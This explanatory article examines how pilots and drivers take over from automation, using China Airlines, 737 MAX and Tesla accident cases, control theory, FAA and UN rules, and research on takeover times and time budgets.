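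Dekker knew he could climb by pulling the control column, which his first instructor had called "the houses lever" because pulling it makes the houses get smaller. But he was afraid to pull it, because he did not know what would happen to the route and restrictions he had carefully programmed before takeoff, or whether he would find them again. He was also sure there was a way to make the automation do what he wanted. Eventually he found the right mode and climbed without touching the column.

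Dekker could predict that the machine would stay level if he did nothing, but not what it would do after he intervened. A person in that position may keep trying small corrections for too long, even when a larger intervention would solve the immediate problem. The delay did no harm here because the controller was patient. Had there been high ground ahead, keeping the programmed route would have mattered far less than climbing immediately. Dekker would probably have been more willing to make the larger intervention if the design had made it obvious how to get the route back.

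### The Tesla crashes

Drivers override phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, and the same kind of input preceded a fatal crash in Texas. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, killing a person inside. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

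These findings are preliminary and do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). That is compatible with the NTSB's account, in which the driver both engaged the system and overrode it. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that the driver reported having passed out. It also says the NTSB found that the driver caused the crash, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. A deliberate press, a mistaken one and a loss of consciousness would call for quite different remedies, and only the deliberate press would be a decision to override.

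Two other crashes, both in October 2025, killed the drivers of Teslas that had stopped in freeway traffic lanes. In Florida, on the evening of 6 October, a truck clipped a Model 3 standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 and pushed it into a second truck. Police said they did not know why the car had stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. In Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup rear-ended another stationary Model 3.

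The link to driver assistance comes from journalists, who matched the crashes to Tesla's filings with NHTSA. Electrek matched the Florida crash by its place, time and vehicle, and Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, did the same for the Arizona crash. If the matches are right, Tesla recorded each car at 0 mph with driver assistance "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted the crash narrative and the software version in both filings, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. The reporting rule covers any crash in which the system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so a filing does not by itself show that the system stopped the car.

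Electrek suggests phantom braking as the obvious explanation, but accepts that a medical emergency, with the system holding the car, would also fit. NHTSA's investigation gives some reason to doubt phantom braking, since the cars in the complaints it examined slowed but did not stop, though it doesn't rule out a rarer fault.

An alert driver in a car that has stopped like this faces a very different override threshold from one at highway speed, because staying put is extremely dangerous and moving off slowly with a clear view ahead is much less risky. If *F* is five times *H*, the threshold is 5/6, so the driver should move off unless at least 83% sure that something real is in the way. Nobody has established publicly whether either of the drivers who died was able to make that choice.

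## Disconnecting the automation and the state it leaves behind

Disconnecting a machine is often the easiest part of a takeover. A pilot can press a button on the control wheel, and a driver can press the brake. The machine then stops sending commands, but the effects of its earlier commands remain. The person must immediately deal with the condition in which the machine left the task, called the *inherited state*.

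Part of that state may be an unfinished manoeuvre. An autopilot descending at 1,500 feet a minute is eight seconds from a planned level-off 200 feet below. If the pilot disconnects it at that point, the aircraft will go on descending unless the pilot levels it. The pilot also inherits the speed and the *trim*, a setting that holds the aircraft's attitude so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. (A software agent can similarly leave a job half done.)

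A pilot taking over can read speed and altitude from the instruments, but a disturbance that the autopilot has been cancelling is much harder to see, because the instruments look normal as long as the correction works.

### Why the instruments can look normal

Suppose ice on the right wing makes an aircraft roll to the right, and the autopilot needs 30% of its full roll control to stop it. A very simple autopilot would apply control in proportion to the error, which here is how far the aircraft is banked from wings level. If it applies 10% of full control for each degree of error, it takes a three-degree error to produce the necessary 30%, so the aircraft settles with its right wing three degrees low, a lean that an attentive pilot could see.

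Engineers usually remove a lasting error by adding an *integral term*, which accumulates the error over time:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ ∫ *e* d*t*

Here *u* is the controller's output, *e* is the error, and the two *K*s set how strongly the controller responds to the present error and to the accumulated error. While the wing is low, the integral grows and the autopilot applies more control, which raises the wing. The integral stops growing only when the error reaches zero, and at that point the first term contributes nothing and the integral supplies the whole 30%. Because the wings are then level, the pilot has lost the best visible sign of the ice.

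Suppose full roll control would accelerate the aircraft in roll at 20 degrees per second squared. The autopilot's 30% is then cancelling a disturbance of 6 degrees per second squared. If the autopilot disconnects and the pilot applies no roll control, the aircraft rolls to the right with that acceleration. After *t* seconds the bank is ½ × 6 × *t*², which is 12 degrees after two seconds.

| Roll control the autopilot was using | Bank after 1 second | Bank after 2 seconds | Bank after 3 seconds |
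|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1° | 4° | 9° |
| 30% | 3° | 12° | 27° |
| 60% | 6° | 24° | 54° |

These figures ignore damping, the air's resistance to a wing's roll. With a damping time constant of one second, the bank in the 30% case would be about 7 degrees after two seconds instead of 12. Even so, a pilot who looked only at the attitude indicator before disconnecting could not tell the three cases apart.

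The autopilot can also run out of roll control. If the ice builds up until cancelling its effect would take 110% of full roll control, the autopilot applies full control and the aircraft still rolls, slowly at first. A pilot who then disconnects the autopilot and applies full roll control can't stop the roll either without something more, such as rudder.

### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers' standard method for avoiding a jolt when control passes between a person and a controller is *bumpless transfer*, in which the side taking over starts from the other side's last output. When an operator hands a valve to an automatic controller, the controller sets its integral term so that its total output matches the valve's current position. If the valve is 40% open and the current error accounts for 5%, the integral starts at 35%. When the operator takes over, the manual setting starts at the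 controller's last output and stays there until the operator changes it.

In the icy aircraft, this would leave the control at 30% after disconnection and keep the wings level. The pilot would have time, but would not know why the control was at 30%, whether it had been at 10% a minute earlier, or how close it was to the limit. If the ice then broke off, the same 30% would roll the aircraft to the left at 6 degrees per second squared.

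A smooth transfer can therefore make the pilot too confident. The jolt of a bumpy transfer, which Woods and Sarter warned about, is dangerous, but the pilot can at least tell from it that something was wrong.

### China Airlines 006: an autopilot at its limit

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The other three engines then tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it could resist only with the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorder.

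| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects | 64° right |

The autopilot hid the problem for only about a minute after the engine failed completely, not until the captain disconnected it, as people often say. During that minute, the bank hardly changed while the wheel moved to its limit. After that the autopilot could not hold the aircraft, and for some 50 seconds the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right. The captain did not notice, although he was watching the airspeed indicator right beside it. The aircraft had slowed from about 250 to 221 knots, and he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster.

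Over the next three or four seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed the control that had been resisting the roll, and then went to the right. The captain had become disoriented, and the NTSB concluded that his inputs had probably made things worse. The aircraft rolled completely over and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes before he regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

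The wheel's position had shown all along how much the autopilot was correcting, but the captain did not regularly check it and did not have his hands on it. China Airlines' training manual had a good procedure for an engine failure. The pilot was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot, keeping a firm hold on the controls. The trim would counter most of the disturbance before the pilot took over.

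The NTSB blamed distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot, and found no sign that fatigue had impaired the captain. The finding about fatigue is hard to be sure of, since it was about 2:14 a.m. in Taipei and the aircraft had been flying for some ten hours. Fatigue might help to explain why he missed a 50-second warning, but not why he noticed nothing in the minute before it, when the attitude indicator showed almost nothing unusual.

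### China Airlines 140: a crew pushing against the autopilot

Nine years later, on 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. In this case, the crew caused the disturbance that the autopilot was counteracting.

According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever. This selected go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. Thirteen seconds later, one pilot engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot, but thought the crew probably wanted the autopilots to return the aircraft to its descent path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots commanded a climb instead. On the captain's instructions, the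 first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

The wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the whole stabiliser, which has a much stronger effect because its area is about three times that of the elevators. As the first officer pushed, the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up in about 18 seconds, close to its limit. The FAA's accident summary, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, describes this movement as compensation for the first officer's input. The stabiliser's angle behaved like the integral term in the earlier example, building up for as long as his push kept the aircraft from climbing.

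For a while the elevators and the stabiliser roughly cancelled each other out, and the aircraft descended. The first officer pressed the trim switch three times, but it did nothing while an autopilot was engaged. At about 700 feet he disconnected both autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. Two seconds later he told the captain, "I still cannot push it down."

He had disconnected the right system, but he still had to undo what it had done. The trim switch should now have worked, but neither pilot seems to have realised that the stabiliser was the problem. Eight seconds after the disconnection, a protective function increased the engine power because the aircraft was close to stalling. The extra power pushed the nose up further. The captain took the controls and reduced the power, then gave up the landing and applied full power. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, and the aircraft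 stalled and crashed 56 seconds after the autopilots disconnected.

The crew pushed against the autopilot for half a minute. On this aircraft, pilots could legitimately push or pull to help the autopilot join the radio beam to the runway, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought this might have led the crew to believe they could override it throughout an approach. The flight manual warned against doing so in go-around mode, but the commission considered the wording hard to understand.

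Airbus had already designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had classed the change as recommended, and China Airlines had not yet made it to this aircraft. The modification became mandatory after the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also recommended a warning for a stabiliser that was nearing an out-of-trim position or had been moving for a long time, whether or not the autopilot was engaged. This condition matters because the first officer most needed the warning after he had disconnected the autopilot.

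### The 737 MAX: a function that worked with the autopilot off

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, disconnecting the autopilot could not have solved the problem, because the aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to operate in manual flight. With the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered it repeatedly.

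Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* why the stabiliser's behaviour would have seemed unpredictable. The autopilot, MCAS and another function called speed trim could all drive the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. If the autopilot was trimming the nose down, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor. If MCAS was doing it, pulling back did not stop the motor, because Boeing had designed that cutout to be disabled while MCAS was active. A pilot who did not know which function was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether pulling back would stop it.

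The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, but the captain kept the aircraft under control by using a thumb switch on the column to restore the nose-up trim after each activation. Barshi and colleagues count 21 activations before he asked the first officer to take over. The captain never said what he had been doing, and may not have been fully aware of it himself.

At that moment the aircraft was flying normally and in trim, so its physical state was fairly easy to take over. But it was in trim only because the captain kept correcting the trim, and the first officer did not know that he had to do the same. He made much shorter corrections, so the nose-down trim built up, and about a minute later the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

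A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They stopped MCAS with two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor and landed safely. They reported several of the faults afterwards but did not mention using the switches.

Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* says the Ethiopian crew also used the switches, after two MCAS activations and without first countering all of the nose-down trim. This stopped MCAS but left them only a hand-operated wheel for moving the stabiliser, which was extremely hard to turn at the aircraft's high speed. The crew eventually turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

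The order of the steps was crucial. The pilots could have used the thumb switches to restore the trim and then cut off the motor before MCAS activated again. If they cut off the motor first, they lost the quickest way to correct the trim MCAS had left. This is easy to say afterwards, but the crew had only seconds between activations, and a stall warning was shaking the captain's control column.

Investigators disagree on how much this crew knew about MCAS. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that flight crews had lacked documentation on it. The NTSB called this misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. Sending that information does not show how well the two pilots understood MCAS. In any case, a pilot who knows which switches stop a function also needs to know what to correct before using them.

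### What the US rules require

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the current US requirements for disconnecting an airliner's autopilot. The requirements are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1329) and apply to new designs and significant changes to existing ones.

Under the federal rule *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* (eCFR), disconnecting any automatic control function under normal conditions may cause no more than a "minor" *transient*. A transient is a disturbance in the controls or flight path that neither the crew's inputs nor the environment explains. A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can easily handle it. The same limit applies to engaging the system or switching modes.

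In rare or abnormal conditions, the rule allows a "significant" transient, which may cause non-fatal injuries and significantly reduce safety margins, but recovering from it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. These limits depend on what the pilot has to do and set no maximum angle of bank. That is sensible, since a 12-degree bank is minor at cruising altitude but could be serious just above a runway. However, the manufacturer and the regulator then have to judge what an ordinary pilot can manage when surprised.

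Several other requirements bear on the accidents:

- Both pilots must have a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on their control wheels.
- A distinct visual and audible warning must follow when the autopilot disconnects.
- The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force against it.
- The displays must show the current mode, any armed modes and any mode transitions. The position of a selector switch does not count as showing the mode.

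The requirement about force addresses what went wrong at Nagoya. The captain of China Airlines 006 needed a display of how much control the autopilot was using, but nothing in the section requires one. The disconnection warning signals that the pilots now have control, but it doesn't indicate whether they will have to hold the wheel at 7 degrees or at 20. Applying the section would probably not have revealed the MCAS problem either, because the section covers flight guidance systems, and MCAS was a flight-control function for manual flight.

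### Partial disconnection in cars

A driver can disconnect some of a car's automation and leave the rest running. Speed control and steering assistance are often separate functions, and the same driver input can affect them differently. This varies between manufacturers, and sometimes between settings or software versions of the same car.

| Driver's input | Common effect | What may still be active |
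|---|---|---|
| Pressing the brake | Cancels speed control | Steering assistance, in some cars |
| Pressing the accelerator | Overrides speed control until the driver lifts off | Speed control, which then resumes, and steering assistance |
| Turning the wheel firmly | Overrides or cancels steering assistance | Speed control, in some cars |
| Pressing a cancel button | Cancels the function that the button controls | Any function with its own switch |

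Suppose a driver steers around some debris and hears a chime as the steering assistance switches off. The speed control may still be set to 70 mph, with the car going slower only because of the vehicle in front, but the driver could easily assume that the whole system had disconnected. When that vehicle turns off the road, the car speeds up, gaining about 9 mph in four seconds at a gentle one metre per second squared. The driver is in much the same position as Degani on the exit ramp, with the added confusion of having just taken over the steering.

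The opposite mistake is to think that a function is still on when it has been cancelled. A driver in a bend might touch the brake to slow down, without realising that in this car the brake also cancels the steering assistance. At 30 metres a second (67 mph), a bend with a radius of 900 metres requires a sideways acceleration of one metre per second squared. If the wheels straightened at once, the car would be half a metre off its path after one second. A car in the middle of a typical motorway lane has about 0.9 metres on each side, so it would start to leave the lane after about 1.3 seconds. A driver with a firm grip on the wheel, much as the 747 training manual advised, would prevent this.

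Cancelling speed control can also slow the car. On a hill, the system may have been using a lot of engine power while the driver's foot was off the accelerator. When it disconnects, the power drops to match the pedal. The slowing can be strong in an electric car that brakes with its motor whenever the driver lifts off. A bumpless transfer would keep the previous power for a moment, but few drivers who had just pressed the brake would want that.

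Automatic emergency braking normally stays on after the driver cancels cruise control, so the car can still brake by itself after a driver turns off cruise control because of phantom braking. Leaving emergency braking on is usually right because it may prevent a crash, but a second unexpected braking does not necessarily mean that the cancel button failed.

Manufacturers should probably let small inputs override one function temporarily and provide one obvious action that ends both steering assistance and speed control. The display should show each function that is still on, including the emergency functions. If every input disconnected everything, drivers would know what was still active, but someone who only wanted to steer around a pothole would also lose speed control, perhaps with a truck close behind. Drivers can find out how their own car behaves by trying each input on a quiet, straight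 road, with both hands on the wheel.

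## How long a takeover takes and how much time to allow

A driver can cancel a car's automation in a fraction of a second, but may need much longer to be ready to drive. A Level 3 car therefore has to request a takeover early. Published estimates of takeover time range from under one second to nearly twenty, partly because researchers stop timing at different moments.

### When the clock stops

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone when the car issues a takeover request. In this made-up example, she looks up after 0.7 seconds, has her hands on the wheel after 1.8, starts to brake deliberately after 2.9, and is driving steadily again after 12. Any of these four times could reasonably be called her response time.

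Under the international standard ISO 21959, takeover time ends at "the start of manual driving". Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some measure to the moment the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues use the second definition, which also applies here.

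Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver has the car under control. Someone could turn the wheel two degrees just by grabbing it clumsily. *Stabilisation time* runs until the car's speed and position have settled again. It is harder to measure because researchers have to decide what counts as settled. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, from sideways acceleration to comfort, and found no generally accepted criterion.

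These differences matter when comparing two cars. If one manufacturer reports the time until the driver's hands are on the wheel and another reports the time until the first deliberate input, the first car's drivers could seem to take over a second sooner even if both cars' drivers behaved identically.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the takeover request started a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had little reason to hurry.

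Many of the studies had compared two conditions directly, which is the best evidence on what causes the differences.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
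| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone* | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

The effect of holding a device is probably smaller than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, holding a device raised the predicted takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. They recommended mounting the device, since drivers need time to put down a handheld one and move their arms. They found no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

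The effect of practice is one reason to distrust the overall average. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition. Many of the measured takeovers were therefore not their first, whereas a driver on the road may not have had a takeover request for months. The average also leaves out participants who never responded, the drivers a designer should worry about most.

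Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, because they use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. The 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects the deadlines that experimenters set, and is not a human limit. A shorter takeover time is also not necessarily better, because some of the fastest responses in the literature involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

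Nearly all of these studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues contrasted the 2.72 seconds with data that Favarò and colleagues gathered on 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds.

The 1.14-second figure from real cars is not safe to use for someone who has been watching a film. Drivers in the real cars reacted more than twice as fast, but not necessarily because the danger was real. If they were trained testers watching the road, as is usual when companies test such cars, they would have been faster in a simulator too. In Zhang and colleagues' model, just moving from Level 3 to Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching, cut the predicted time from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds. The realism of the simulator made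 no significant difference.

### The budget and the buffer

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point at which the machine can no longer cope. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The actual buffer is known only after a takeover, so a designer has to plan it using a predicted takeover time. If the car allows 3 seconds for the driver to respond plus a 5-second buffer, but the driver takes 6 seconds to respond, only 2 seconds of buffer remain. The buffer therefore has to be long enough to cover errors in the prediction and still give the driver time to brake or steer.

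Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so they use up part of any extra time they are given. Liang and colleagues tabulate results from experiments by Gold and colleagues (2013), at 120 km/h, and Wu and colleagues (2024), at 60 km/h. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Experiment | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Average buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
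| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| Gold and colleagues | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

When Gold and colleagues added two seconds to the time budget, drivers took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, so the buffer grew by about 1.2 seconds. In the other experiment, the takeover time levelled off, so nearly all the time added beyond 7 seconds became buffer.

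Liang and colleagues estimated how large a buffer should be by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget recommended in each of ten studies. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, so the buffer made up more than two-thirds of the budget. Research that concentrates on speeding up the driver's first response therefore addresses the smaller part of the budget.

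The 6 seconds is a rough figure. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest one the researchers tested, and a longer one might have worked better. Three of the recommendations were minimums, such as "at least 7 seconds", which the calculation treats as exact. However, the average buffer falls to about 5.3 seconds without the 15-second recommendation from Wu and colleagues.

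### An example at 120 km/h

At 120 km/h, a car covers 33.3 metres a second. Suppose it detects a blocked lane and issues a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach the obstacle, a common time budget in experiments. The obstacle is then 233 metres away. A driver who takes 2.9 seconds to respond, about the average that Gold and colleagues measured with this time budget, travels 97 metres in that time and has 137 metres left.

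Braking from speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At a firm 6 metres per second squared, that is 93 metres, so the average driver stops with about 44 metres to spare. (This assumes that the car holds its speed until the driver acts. Many systems would already be slowing down.)

But takeover times are skewed: most drivers respond fairly quickly, and a few take far longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If the mean is *m* and the standard deviation is *s*, its two parameters are

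σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln *m* − σ²/2.

With a mean of 2.9 seconds and an assumed standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, σ is about 0.46 and μ about 0.96. Each percentile is exp(μ + *z*σ), where *z* is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th.

| Driver | Takeover time | Distance used | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.6 s | 87 m | 146 m |
| Mean | 2.9 s | 97 m | 137 m |
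| 95th percentile | 5.5 s | 185 m | 49 m |
| 99th percentile | 7.6 s | 252 m | none |

The driver at the 95th percentile would need to brake at more than 11 metres per second squared, which most cars can't do even on a dry road. The driver at the 99th percentile would hit the obstacle before responding. A driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared has to start within 4.2 seconds to stop in time. About 15% of drivers would start too late, although some of them could still steer around the obstacle.

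The same arithmetic can give a time budget, of which stopping takes *v*/2*a* seconds, or 2.8 seconds here. A budget based on the mean takeover time would be 5.7 seconds, which is too short for more than a third of drivers. The budget would have to be 8.3 seconds to cover 95% of drivers and 10.4 seconds to cover 99%. For a 10.4-second budget, the car would have to recognise the obstacle from about 345 metres away.

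These results depend on the assumed spread and shape of the distribution. Körber and colleagues (2016) measured standard deviations between 0.88 and 1.44 seconds in similar urgent takeovers, so the 1.4 seconds assumed here is towards the high end. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the 99th percentile falls to 6.0 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted the averages of the studies well, but this does not show that it fits individual drivers, especially the slowest. A curve fitted to alert volunteers also will not describe a driver who has fallen asleep.

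### Why one budget doesn't suit everyone

A fixed time budget has to work for a driver who is already looking at the road and for one who is typing on a phone, and at different speeds. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 7 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

A time budget can be too long because drivers who see nothing wrong may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that takeover quality rises as the budget grows, peaks, and then slowly falls. They inferred this from the general trend of earlier results, and it is still unclear where the peak is. One team that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds considered 10 seconds acceptable, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds over 15.

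Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will take in this situation and adds a buffer. Cameras and sensors in the steering wheel and pedals could show whether the driver is looking at the road and is physically ready. This seems sensible for a motorway exit that can be predicted well in advance, since the car can time its request accordingly. It helps much less with a sudden obstacle, because the car cannot request a takeover until it has detected the problem, even if it predicts that the driver will be slow.

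Predicting takeover time by monitoring the driver may also miss a more important factor, the type of hazard ahead. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, put drivers in a simulator with either a moving pedestrian or a stationary crash ahead. The drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a working-memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the other task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crash. If this holds on real roads, a car can't set a good time budget without identifying the hazard ahead, and it may be requesting a takeover because the scene is unclear.

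### Hands first, understanding later

People can get back to the controls before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues report that Zeeb and colleagues (2016) and Yoon and Ji (2019) both noticed that drivers take about the same time to become physically ready in different takeover scenarios. This suggests that reaching for the wheel is mostly a reflex, because drivers who first worked out what was happening should take longer to reach for it in a complicated situation. Gold and colleagues reported that drivers had low situation awareness when they had 7 seconds to take over, although they made their first input after 2.9 seconds on average.

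This evidence is suggestive but indirect. How quickly drivers move their hands is a poor measure of what they understand, because they could be thinking about the road while reaching for the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. But understanding that they need to take over is much easier for drivers than understanding why, or what the traffic in the next lane is about to do.

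The buffer must give the driver time to reach this later understanding and stabilise the car, as well as to brake if necessary. One study of fatigued drivers tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' chosen limit. The limit applied only to collisions, so a driver given 4 seconds may still swerve or be confused.

The studies contain very little about how long people take to infer what the *machine* was doing. Zhang and colleagues included only takeovers in response to a request or a critical event on the road, timed from that request or event. They excluded studies in which the two came at different moments, because it was unclear which one the driver had responded to. They examined 18 variables, but the machine's plan was not one of them.

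In many experiments, the driver hardly needs to know what the car was about to do. In a typical scenario, two crashed vehicles block the lane. Once the driver looks up, the reason for the request is obvious, and the right response is to brake or change lanes, whatever the car was going to do. Taking over would be harder if the car requested it halfway through a lane change and the driver couldn't tell whether the car was moving over for an exit, avoiding something ahead or making a mistake. The driver might still steer within 3 seconds, but could steer the wrong way.

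The closest evidence in the meta-analysis is that takeover requests indicating where the hazard is did not shorten the average takeover time. Drivers may have already been able to see the hazard, or they may make their first input before using the information. In either case, takeover time is a poor measure of whether an explanation helped. Zhang and colleagues noted that such requests might still improve the quality of the takeover.

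To measure the missing interval, researchers could keep the hazard the same, vary what drivers know about the car's plan, and time the first *correct* action. Until someone does this, 2.7 seconds can't be taken as the time it takes to understand an opaque machine. The figure applies even less to takeovers that the driver has to start, because there is no request to measure from.

### The rules for cars

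The main international rules on takeover requests are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The required timing depends on the cause:

- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.
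- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects it.
- The car must also make a request as soon as it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

The car keeps driving during the takeover request and must escalate the request within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", stopping with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately.

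In the earlier example, 10 seconds would be enough for more than 99% of drivers to respond. Under the regulation, the car must keep managing the situation, including by emergency braking, until the driver takes over or the car has stopped, whereas in most experiments the car hits something if the driver exceeds the time budget. Keeping the car in control is a much better way to deal with the slowest drivers than trying to find a budget long enough for all of them.

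At 120 km/h, a car that holds its speed for 10 seconds covers 333 metres. Under the regulation, the car should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre, and stopping at that rate takes another 139 metres. For a planned event such as an exit, the request would therefore have to come at least 472 metres beforehand.

Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was for the two drivers who died in stationary Teslas. The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest, but a car that can't change lanes by itself may have to stop in its lane. In a severe failure, the driver may get the least time to take over and the car may be least able to help.

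During a takeover request, the regulation lets a driver switch the system off by taking hold of the wheel only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. (The driver can still override the system by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.) The attention check is useful, but someone can look at the road and not yet understand the situation. Once the system is off, the regulation forbids the car from switching to a partly automated mode that continuously steers or controls the speed.

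Newer systems may come under different rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a representative of Japan said at a UN meeting in March that the drafts relied more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157.

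### The times assumed for pilots

The US rule on autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, assumes that the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time" after a malfunction. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which advises manufacturers on how to comply, gives specific times for this. In a test, the manufacturer introduces a failure and the test pilot deliberately waits before recovering.

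The wait has two parts. The first lasts until a pilot flying without a view outside could be expected to recognise that action is needed. If the autopilot suddenly drives a control to its limit, the manufacturer should not normally assume that recognition takes less than 1 second. The pilot then waits another 3 seconds in climb, cruise, descent or holding, or 1 second when manoeuvring or on approach, where the FAA expects pilots to be watching more closely. In the last 80 feet or so before landing, the pilot may react without delay.

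In the icy aircraft described earlier, with damping included, the bank angle would grow to about 7 degrees in 2 seconds and 18 degrees in 4. So a failure looks much worse in a test that assumes a longer delay.

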